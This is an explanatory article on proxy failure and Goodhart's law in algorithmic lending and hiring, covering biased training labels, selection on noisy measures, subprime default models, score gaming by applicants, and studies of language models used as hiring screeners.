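# Proxy failure in deployed AI systems: how optimising flawed data causes harm in lending and hiring

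## How a scoring system is given its objective

A scoring system is software that turns facts about a person into a number, which an organisation uses to make a decision about that person. Banks score loan applicants, and employers score job applicants. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives the scoring rule from records of past cases instead of developers writing it by hand.

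An organisation has a goal, such as hiring people who will do the job well. Software cannot optimise that goal directly, because nobody knows at the time of the decision how well an applicant will work, and nobody can measure it exactly even years later. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Proxy failure is the harm or lost value that results when a system does well on the proxy but badly on the goal. Some cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target.

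In lending and hiring, the proxy often comes from records of what earlier loan officers and managers decided. A system can then do exactly what its developers built it to do and still reject applicants the organisation would have wanted.

### From goal to decision

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that a company that wants software to sort its job applicants lacks the information it needs. It would like to know each applicant's productivity, but the applicant has not worked there yet. The natural substitute is the performance of similar people the company hired before. They point out that "algorithm" here refers to two programs. The trainer uses the past records to produce the screener, which takes one applicant's details and returns a score. Applicants deal only with the screener, but how it scores them is determined entirely by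 what people gave the trainer.

The trainer needs training data, which looks much like a spreadsheet with one row for each past employee. Some columns hold the inputs, written X, which are what the company knew when the person applied. Another column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The company has no column for "does the job well", but it knows whom its managers promoted, so the developers use promotion as the proxy. The label for each employee is the yes or no recorded in their file.

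The outcome a hiring model is trained to predict affects who gets hired. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of police recruitment, where some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. A department that trains its model on arrests will rank the first kind of applicant highly and, over time, hire mostly them. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made the same point in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. An employer asks for "good" candidates, the developers have to translate that into something specific and measurable, and reasonable people will disagree about the translation. Each version may also affect legally protected groups differently.

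Some labels used to train scoring systems record events, and others record opinions. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness and supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance. A default is an event, but a review is a supervisor's opinion, so a model trained on reviews learns to predict supervisors' opinions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) treats predicting later outcomes and imitating past judgments as separate kinds of automation. Hiring systems use both kinds of label. The paper's examples include sales figures for sales representatives and one-year retention for flight attendants, which are events, and client ratings for tutors, which are opinions. Promotion, when used as a label, also records an opinion.

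Once they have the data and label, the developers choose a loss function, a formula that penalises each prediction according to how far it misses the label. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty over the training data as small as possible, and this is the model's only objective. The developers then check the model on a "hold-out" set of past cases kept out of training, to see whether its predictions are also accurate for new people.

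The finished model gives each applicant a score, here a number between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. In the formal model in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024), a profit-maximising employer hires everyone whose expected productivity exceeds the wage, and a bank can treat the probability of repayment in the same way. For a yes-or-no outcome, the cut-off depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. If wrongly passing a person causes a loss of *a* and wrongly rejecting one causes a loss of *b*, then passing someone with score *s* has the lower expected loss when (1 − s)a is less than sb, that is, when s is above a/(a + b). Equal losses give a cut-off of 0.5. A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would lend only to applicants with a repayment score above 0.9.

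Kasy's rule maximises profit because the score in that model is the expected contribution to profit. The company in the example instead uses the expected chance of promotion as its score.

### Why the score equals the average label

Take all the past employees who have exactly the same inputs. The model has nothing to tell them apart by, so it must give them all one score, s. Let p be the share of them whom managers promoted, and code promotion as 1 and its absence as 0. Under squared error, the penalty is the square of the distance between score and label, and the average penalty for this set of people is

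p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on s, so the whole expression is smallest when s equals p. The best score is therefore the share of these people whom managers promoted.

Log loss, the other common choice, is also minimised at s = p. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa give the penalty as −log s for a person with label 1 and −log(1 − s) for a person with label 0. The average penalty is −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s), and its slope, (s − p)/(s(1 − s)), is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above it.

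When nothing restricts the form of the model, one can minimise the expected loss separately for every possible combination of inputs, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows. The ideal model is then a list of averages, one per combination. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, calls it a "statistical lookup table". Mathematicians write it E[Y′|X], the expected value of the label Y′ given the inputs X. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses Y for the true outcome, which the organisation cares about, and Y′ for the label that stands in for it.

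Real models only approximate this list. The number of possible input combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so most combinations never occur in the data, and the trainer has to pool data from people with similar inputs. Better methods and more data bring the model closer to E[Y′|X], but whether that is also close to E[Y|X] depends on how the label was produced.

For the promotion model one can write the dependence out. Among people with given inputs,

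chance of promotion = (share who are good × chance that managers promote a good one) + (share who are not good × chance that managers promote one who is not).

The shares describe the employees and the chances describe the managers, but training uses only the left-hand side. A score of 0.45 may mean that 45% of such people are good and managers promoted all of them, or that all are good and managers passed over more than half. The loss is the same in both cases, so the model cannot tell them apart, and its score combines the employees' quality with the managers' habits.

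Only some flaws in a label have this effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, additional inputs will in general still improve predictions of the true outcome. Random noise averages out over many cases, but a systematic difference, which they call label bias, does not. Training on more cases only makes the model's estimate of that difference more precise. The objective is then misspecified, meaning that it differs systematically from the goal however well the training goes.

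### The promotion example in numbers

Suppose a company has two groups of 1,000 employees, A and B, and 400 people in each group are good at their jobs. Managers promoted 75% of the good employees in A, 45% of the good employees in B, and nobody else. The developers train a model to predict promotion, using inputs that reveal how good each person is and which group they are in. The model learns the average label for each kind of employee, so its scores match the managers' promotion rates, which are 75% for good employees in A, 45% for good employees in B, and zero for everyone else.

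| Employees with the same inputs | Number | Promoted | Score | Result at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, group A | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | All pass |
| Good, group B | 400 | 180 | 0.45 | None pass |
| Not good, group A | 600 | 0 | 0 | None pass |
| Not good, group B | 600 | 0 | 0 | None pass |

The company now applies the model to new candidates who resemble its past employees. The model passes every good candidate from A and rejects every good candidate from B. When managers made the decisions, a good employee in B was 30 percentage points less likely to be promoted than an equally good one in A, and the model widens that gap to 100 points.

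The cut-off widened the gap, not the learning step, since 0.75 and 0.45 are the managers' own rates. Managers accepted some good people in B and rejected others, so 180 still got through, whereas a fixed threshold treats everyone with the same score alike. The result depends heavily on where the cut-off is set, since 0.4 would pass all 800 good candidates and 0.8 would pass none. Ranking the candidates would not help when places are short. If the company had 400 places and filled them from the top score down, all 400 would go to group A.

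Yet the model is optimal for its label. A second model, which ignores group and gives every good employee the overall promotion rate of 0.6 (480 out of 800), passes all the good candidates and no others, as the company wanted. But its total squared error over the 2,000 employees is 192, against 174 for the first model, and its decisions match the promotion record in 84% of cases, against 86%. The first model would also do better on a hold-out set, because the same managers produced the labels there. However, the first model correctly judges whether someone is good at the job for only 80% of people, while the second does so for all of them.

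The company cannot make that last comparison because real personnel files don't record who is good, as the example does. The company can count only promotions, which went to 300 of the 1,000 people in A and 180 of the 1,000 in B. Even-handed managers who promoted 75% of good employees in both groups would have produced the same totals if B had contained only 240 good people.

The numbers in this invented example are more extreme than they would be in practice, where inputs reveal quality imperfectly, scores spread over a range, and some people from each group usually fall on each side of the cut-off. The mechanism also occurs in real systems. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) uses cases from health care to show that algorithms that predict mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up.

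### What "without malicious capability" means

The promotion model causes harm without any hostile aim, deception or unusual ability. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such programs have "no ulterior motives or hidden agenda", since they only optimise the given outcome on the given data. A clerk with a spreadsheet could work out the model's four averages in a few minutes.

A company delegates decisions to a scoring system when it lets a cut-off score determine who goes forward. Until then, a score of 0.45 in a file harms no one. This delegation can be extensive. Wang and colleagues report that Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning in lending, advertised that 73% of its loans were fully automated.

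The people behind the system need not be malicious either. Barocas and Selbst accept that a prejudiced employer could use data mining to find innocent-looking inputs that track race or sex, and use them to hide deliberate discrimination. But they worry more about unintended discrimination, which they think is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook. Employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way of hiding it.

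Kleinberg and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the same facts. They argue that the danger comes from the human choices that go into the training algorithm, and that outsiders can examine those choices by inspecting its label, inputs and data, provided that the law makes companies keep them. A manager, by contrast, may not know why one applicant seemed better than another, or may lie about it. Inspection seems able to show which label the developers used. It helps less in judging whether the label was sound, because that depends on what the managers did before the developers started work.

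### Language models as a second kind of scorer

A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write, or follow instructions. It can also score job applicants, but it gets its objective in a different way.

Developers train an LLM in two stages, neither of which has to use an employer's personnel records. The American Federation of Teachers' *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity* describes the first, pre-training, as showing the model a document and having it guess the next word until it guesses correctly. The label is the word that comes next in the document. In post-training, developers adjust the model to behave as they want. Anthropic, for instance, writes that it pre-trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets and then post-trained it to be an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in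 a document it calls Claude's constitution.

An employer gives an LLM screener its objective through a prompt, a written instruction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) turned fourteen LLMs into screeners with a few sentences. They told each model that it was an HR hiring manager, gave it a job posting and a candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They did not define a good candidate or provide past outcomes for the models to learn from.

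A language model can weigh candidates' attributes consistently even when no one has told it what weights to use. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built 10,800 artificial freelancer profiles and 16 project descriptions from the data of a European freelance marketplace. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that the marketplace uses, rate the chance of hiring for all 172,800 pairs. Because they varied each attribute independently, they could estimate how much each one moved the score. A simple weighted sum of attributes, with weights that no one at the marketplace had set, accounted for 90% of the variation. The heaviest penalties fell on freelancers with too little experience or no earlier activity on the platform.

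The prompt helps define the objective, as the label does in the promotion model, and its wording carries a similar risk. Hoffmann and colleagues asked for a hiring probability, and they note that this phrase may have led the model to consider factors other than the recruiter's preferences, such as whether the freelancer would accept the project. A request for a "quality score" might have produced different weights.

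An LLM's objective can also change while employers' records stay the same. Gao and colleagues gave models pairs of profiles that were identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans. The one model from 2023 favoured the white names. None of the models from 2024 or later did so significantly, and most leaned towards the Black names. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the shift. Their evidence fits this explanation but cannot establish it, because they compared the models' answers without varying the training, and successive models also differ in data and size. Whatever the cause, replacing one version of an LLM with the next can change which applicants get through, even if the employer keeps the same prompt.

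## Goodhart's law and measures that were wrong from the start

The promotion records in the earlier example were biased before any developer used them. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a measure works until people start to rely on it. Writers on AI often use the name for both, although a company can find the first problem before it launches a system and may have no way of finding the second that early.

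The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The American psychologist Donald Campbell probably had the idea earlier, since versions of Campbell's law date from 1969. Campbell's law concerns the people an indicator measures. Campbell wrote that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His example was school tests, which are a fair guide to achievement under normal teaching but lose that value when teaching aims to raise scores.

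The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her sentence leaves out the cause, so it fits both Campbell's and Goodhart's accounts. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell was describing people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was describing a breakdown in what one can infer from data once the rules change.

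### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms for this.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, choosing people with high scores also means choosing people whose scores overstate their ability. An employer who interviews 200 candidates and hires the one with the highest rating has probably hired someone who is good but was also lucky in the interview.

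The extremal form of Goodhart's law occurs when a proxy is used to select cases unlike those in which its relationship to the goal was observed. A lender may find that, among customers with one to five credit cards, those with more cards default less. If its model extends this trend beyond five cards, it will rank people with twenty cards among the safest borrowers, including some who are using one card to pay off another.

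In the causal kind of Goodhart's law, the organisation itself changes the proxy. Suppose a bank notices that borrowers with savings accounts repay more reliably, and opens a savings account for every borrower. This doesn't change anyone's ability to repay, and having an account no longer distinguishes the more reliable borrowers from the rest.

Adversarial effects come from other people with their own aims, such as an applicant who fills a CV with words copied from the job advertisement. In some cases, people already had a reason to exploit the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish these from "cobra effects", where the organisation's incentive creates the behaviour. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. A lender that pays brokers for each approved application runs the same risk, because brokers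 may learn which answers on the form lead to approval.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise just from an employer picking high scorers, while causal and adversarial effects require someone to act on the proxy or its causes. Several of these effects often occur together. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, only the regressional effect is unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

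### Selecting on a noisy measure

A simple model shows how large the regressional effect is. Write G for the goal, M for the measure and ξ for the error, so that M = G + ξ. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. The covariance of G and M is then var(G), since independent error adds nothing to it, and the variance of M is var(G) + var(ξ). For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. Hence

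E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A candidate who scores 20 points above average on a test can be expected to be 10 points above average at the job. The employer gets half the gain the score suggested, but a higher score still means a better candidate, so there is no reason to stop selecting by score.

A well-trained prediction model already makes this correction, because its score is the average label among people with the same inputs. The effect matters more when an employer ranks people by raw marks or interview ratings, or when a model was trained on too little data.

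Stronger selection can do harm if the error has a different distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the model M = G + ξ and the independence assumption, and ask what happens as an organisation accepts a smaller and smaller top fraction of cases. They call the law weak when further selection on M becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. With normal errors, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The correlation can become negative with heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

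They show this for a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, in which the chance of an error of size x falls off as a power of x. No candidate can have a G above 1, so a very high M must come mostly from error. A bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same cut-off. Under a power law, those who need a larger error also overshoot by more on average. If the power is β, candidates with goal value g who pass a high cut-off m have an average score of

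m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 3.5 and a cut-off of 3, the worst candidates who pass (g = 0) score 5 on average, while the best (g = 1) score about 4.3. Ranking those who pass by score would therefore put the worst first. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of those selected improves at first, then drops sharply until it is no better than random selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, which most employers would be very pleased with, selecting a group smaller than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule applies to the bad case. When the goal also follows a power law, harm may begin only at a far stricter cut-off, about one case in four million in one of their examples. When the goal has the heavier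 tail, the measure gets better as selection becomes stricter.

A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a power-law tail, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Something similar can still happen if a few people's scores have very large errors. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants invented their CVs and received the ten highest scores. Only a tenth of the hires would have invented CVs if an employer hired the top 100, but all of them would if it hired the top ten.

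Independence is a strong assumption, since the error in a hiring measure may well depend on how good the candidate is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For normal variables with a larger than b, the expected goal among cases above a high cut-off m is approximately

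m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With c = 0 this is the same fraction as before. If a = 4 and b = 1, the fraction is 0.8 when goal and error are unrelated (c = 0), 0.71 when c = 1 and exactly 1 when c = −1. In all three cases the expected goal keeps rising with the cut-off, even though the correlation among those selected goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". The condition that a is larger than b is needed because, if the error varies more than the goal, c can be below −a. Higher scores then go with lower quality across the whole population, even before any selection.

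They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. In this example, the expected goal falls to its minimum as selection increases, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Although this is a single, purpose-built example, it shows that judging whether strong selection is safe requires knowing who has the errors as well as the shape of the error.

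### Is biased data a case of Goodhart's law?

In the promotion example, the error depended on the employee's group, because managers marked down good employees in group B. The error was the same size before and after the company trained a model on the record, so it is hard to identify the collapse that Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires.

Some writers would still count this case under Goodhart's law. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, starts from the fact that most AI approaches optimise metrics, and treats the harms of doing so unthinkingly as one problem under that law. Manheim likewise includes two kinds of badly chosen metric among the failures that Goodhart and Campbell identified: those chosen because they are easy to obtain, and those chosen by people who never settled what they wanted. Promotion qualifies because it is an easily obtained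 substitute for good work.

There is a better argument for this broad reading than loose usage. In the regressional case, which every strict list includes, the relationship between measure and goal across the whole population does not change either. The employer just looks only at the people who score highest on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss a metric that depends on both the goal and another cause that the organisation has ignored, and they classify the result as a worse regressional effect or an extremal one. Managers' favouritism could be that other cause.

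Stricter selection also increases the harm from a bias that was in the measure from the start, even if the size of the bias stays constant. Suppose quality follows the same bell curve in groups A and B, but recorded scores are half a standard deviation too low for everyone in B. With a cut-off at average quality, 50% of A and 31% of B pass, so B's pass rate is 62% of A's. With a cut-off two standard deviations higher, 2.3% of A and 0.6% of B pass, so B's pass rate is only 27% of A's.

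The wording supports the strict reading, since "collapse", "corruption" and "ceases to be" all imply that the measure was once good. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* similarly begins with somebody who sees a real statistical relationship, acts on it and is disappointed. The distinction also matters in practice. With an independent measure of quality, the company could detect the markdown of group B on the day it built the system, but no test on old data can detect damage that applicants or lenders will do later in response to the system. The remedies differ too, since keeping a scoring formula secret may hinder gaming but does not correct a label that was biased from the start.

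El-Mhamdi and Hoang list learning from unrepresentative training data as a question for future work, and suggest that analysing it through Goodhart's law might help with algorithmic fairness.

The practical argument seems decisive for lending and hiring, where "proxy failure" can name all of these problems. Under that usage, personnel records that preserve past discrimination are proxy failures but not strict Goodhart cases. The same is true of the health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. A fairness statistic that companies learn to manipulate after a regulator makes it a target would be a strict case. Missing data on rejected borrowers falls in between, because the gap exists before a lender builds its model but the model's decisions can widen it.

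### Subprime default models

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. After 2000, American lenders increasingly securitised them, meaning they sold them to investors in bundles. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied how this affected the statistical models the industry used to predict defaults.

Those models relied on hard information, which outsiders can verify, mainly the FICO score (a standard American credit score) and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home). A lender could also gather soft information, such as whether the borrower's job looked secure or whether an appraiser had inflated the price of the house. For a lender that kept its loans, and so bore the losses, this could be worth a loan officer's time. A lender that sold them could not prove to investors what the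 officer had learned, so investors paid the same for any two loans with the same interest rate and hard information. The lender then had little reason to find out which borrower was worse and screen that one out. As a result, borrowers with a given FICO score became riskier, even if nobody falsified a score.

The interest rates fit this account. In 1997, FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much of the other information they could get about borrowers.

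Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was low, and applied it to later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. For loans made in 2006, the model's prediction was 25.5 points too low. The errors were largest for borrowers with low FICO scores and high loan-to-value ratios, about whom soft information is most useful. From 2003 on, the errors were also larger for loans with little documentation than for fully documented ones.

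Falling house prices do not fully explain the model's errors. The model was already badly wrong about loans made in 2004, although national prices did not fall in the next two years. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year and included the actual later change in each state's house prices, about half of the error remained. In a control test, models fitted to the earliest low-documentation loans predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000 with an average error near zero. In the version published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues wrote more bluntly that lenders had reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even if unreported ones looked bad.

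This is a case of Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Hard information predicted default reasonably well while lenders also screened borrowers on other things, but it predicted less well once investors' reliance on it removed lenders' reason to do that other screening.

It is less clear how much of the failure this explains. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Both the traditional statistical model and machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate for loans from years other than those they were trained on, including after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes over time in how borrowers' characteristics relate to the later events that trigger default.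 Training on both good and bad economic years made the traditional model more stable but did little for a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

Their results show that a default model can fail without anyone responding to it, but they do not refute the incentive explanation, which also accounts for the pattern of errors across borrowers and for the control test. If the economy moves away from the conditions in the training data, the resulting failure resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal kind. But optimisation did not cause it, so on the strict reading it is not a case of Goodhart's law.

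### Applicants who adapt to the score

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, analyse the reverse of the biased-label problem. In their model the training data are clean, but the people the system later scores alter their inputs, at a cost. The law is named after the second author, so the strict reading is arguably the original one.

The distortion is easy to calculate for a score that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that inflating an input by x costs an applicant kx²/2, measured in points of score. Each unit of inflation adds w points, where w is the input's weight, and the next unit costs kx, so the applicant does best to stop at x = w/k, which raises the score by w²/k. Over all inputs, the inflation of the score is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, the result Hennessy and Goodhart give for quadratic costs.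 With k = 1, a single input with a weight of 3 produces 9 points of inflation, while three inputs with a weight of 1 each produce only 3.

Ridge regression, a common method that penalises squared weights to stop a model from fitting noise, also limits gaming. The right penalty depends on how difficult or expensive manipulation is, so a developer who ignores this will choose the wrong one. Hennessy and Goodhart propose working out how applicants would change their inputs in response to each candidate set of weights, then evaluating the weights on those changed inputs.

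If inflating inputs is equally hard for everyone, all scores rise equally and the ranking stays the same, although a lender with a fixed cut-off accepts too many people. If the difficulty varies, people who can inflate their inputs more easily move up the ranking. If k, which measures this difficulty, falls to a tenth of its old value, the inflation is ten times as large. LLMs have made one input to hiring, the written application, much easier to inflate.

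Tailored cover letters used to help employers judge applicants because they took effort to write. Better-suited candidates found that effort more worthwhile, so on average they sent better letters. Economists call such an action a signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether written applications still worked as a signal on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an LLM to grade how closely proposals fitted the job post, and measured effort as the time between opening the post and applying.

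Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more, and this effort predicted whether those hired would complete the job successfully. By the spring and summer of 2024, the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, while the median time spent had fallen from 42 seconds to 26. The same increase in tailoring was now worth a bid reduction of less than $10, and better-tailored proposals no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to be less tailored. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they could not exclude those proposals.

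The measure improved while its link with the goal weakened, as Goodhart's law predicts. The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, without any signal from writing, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT, though other researchers have sometimes cited them as observed results.

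Other evidence on cover letters mostly agrees about their value as a signal but differs on who benefits from AI. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that access to its AI tool made letters more tailored and brought workers more callbacks. Letters improved most among workers who had previously written poorly. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that LLMs improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not bring more interview invitations, because the gains were in standardised passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode, that generative AI can reveal skill more sharply under some conditions. That could happen if stronger candidates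 benefit more from the tools, but it does not seem to have happened on Freelancer.com.

Employers also increasingly use LLMs to read these applications. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven LLMs write a cover letter for each of 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of these models then scored the candidates 414,000 times, using the CV, the letter, or both. Because every model wrote a letter for every candidate, differences between one candidate's letters could not come from that candidate's qualifications.

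The evaluators largely favoured the same writers. When they saw both the CV and the letter, letters from Gemini 3.5 Flash won 56% of comparisons with other models' letters for the same candidate, while letters from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, won 36%. Several evaluators also favoured their own writing, though Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference. Measurable features of style explained most of the pattern, above all how closely the letter resembled the job advertisement.

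To see whether this could change a shortlist, Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone, then gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another. When everyone used the same model, ordinary variation in scores displaced about two of the top 25 from the shortlist. In the worst pairing, where Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, another 1.8 lost their places, roughly doubling the number of errors. The CVs and advertisements were real, but the researchers had matched them, and no recruiter checked which candidates were better.

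The evaluators favoured certain prose before any applicant adapted to it, so the measure was flawed from the start. The audit alone does not show a measure losing its value through use. The flaw becomes a strict Goodhart case when applicants choose their writing tools to suit the screener, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. An applicant who pays for a better model just to save time changes the score in the same way.

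## How flaws enter the label and the data

Many flaws in lending and hiring data exist before developers receive it. Flaws arise in five ways. Developers may choose the wrong outcome to predict, or one that records someone's biased opinion. The data may include outcomes only for people whom earlier decision-makers accepted. It may describe one group less precisely than another, and it may contain inputs that reveal a trait the developers meant to leave out.

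In each case, a perfect learner with unlimited records of the kind in the file would return the exact average label for every combination of inputs. Any harm it caused would come from the label, the data or the way people use the scores, so a better fitting method would not remove it.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. The team had the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records, whereas researchers can usually study a commercial system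 only from the outside.

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

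Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff for extra help with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

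The cause was the label the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Cost looks like a sensible proxy for need because sicker patients usually cost more, and much of the industry used it. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the data had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty still made it harder for some patients to get to a doctor, and that Black patients' lower trust in health care and doctors' perceptions of them also reduced the care they received.

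The algorithm's scores were well calibrated for both Black and white patients, meaning that predicted and actual costs agreed. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A model that predicted costs perfectly would still rank Black patients below equally sick white patients, because it would rank them by cost. Autor (2025) formalises this in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. The label Y′ may equal the true outcome Y on average across all patients (E[Y′] = E[Y]), while E[Y′ − Y] is negative for Black patients and positive for white patients.

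Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

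All three models identified expensive and sick patients reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Even the highest share was well below the simulated 46.5%, perhaps because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of risk scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

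The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the inputs and training process but had the model predict an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

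Whether a label is right depends on the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, and so carry over inequalities in pay and employment. This historical bias (unequal past treatment recorded in the data) does not make default the wrong label for a lender that wants its loans repaid. The hospital's label was wrong for its goal of finding sick people because it undercounted illness in one group.

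### A label that records a biased judgement

When the label is a promotion or a supervisor's rating, a perfect learner reproduces the managers' own rates, including their bias, as in the promotion example. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove more generally that if a model predicts a human decision for everyone who was subject to it, greater bias against a group either makes the predictions for that group less favourable or leaves them unchanged. They note that developers of hiring software commonly use such decisions as labels.

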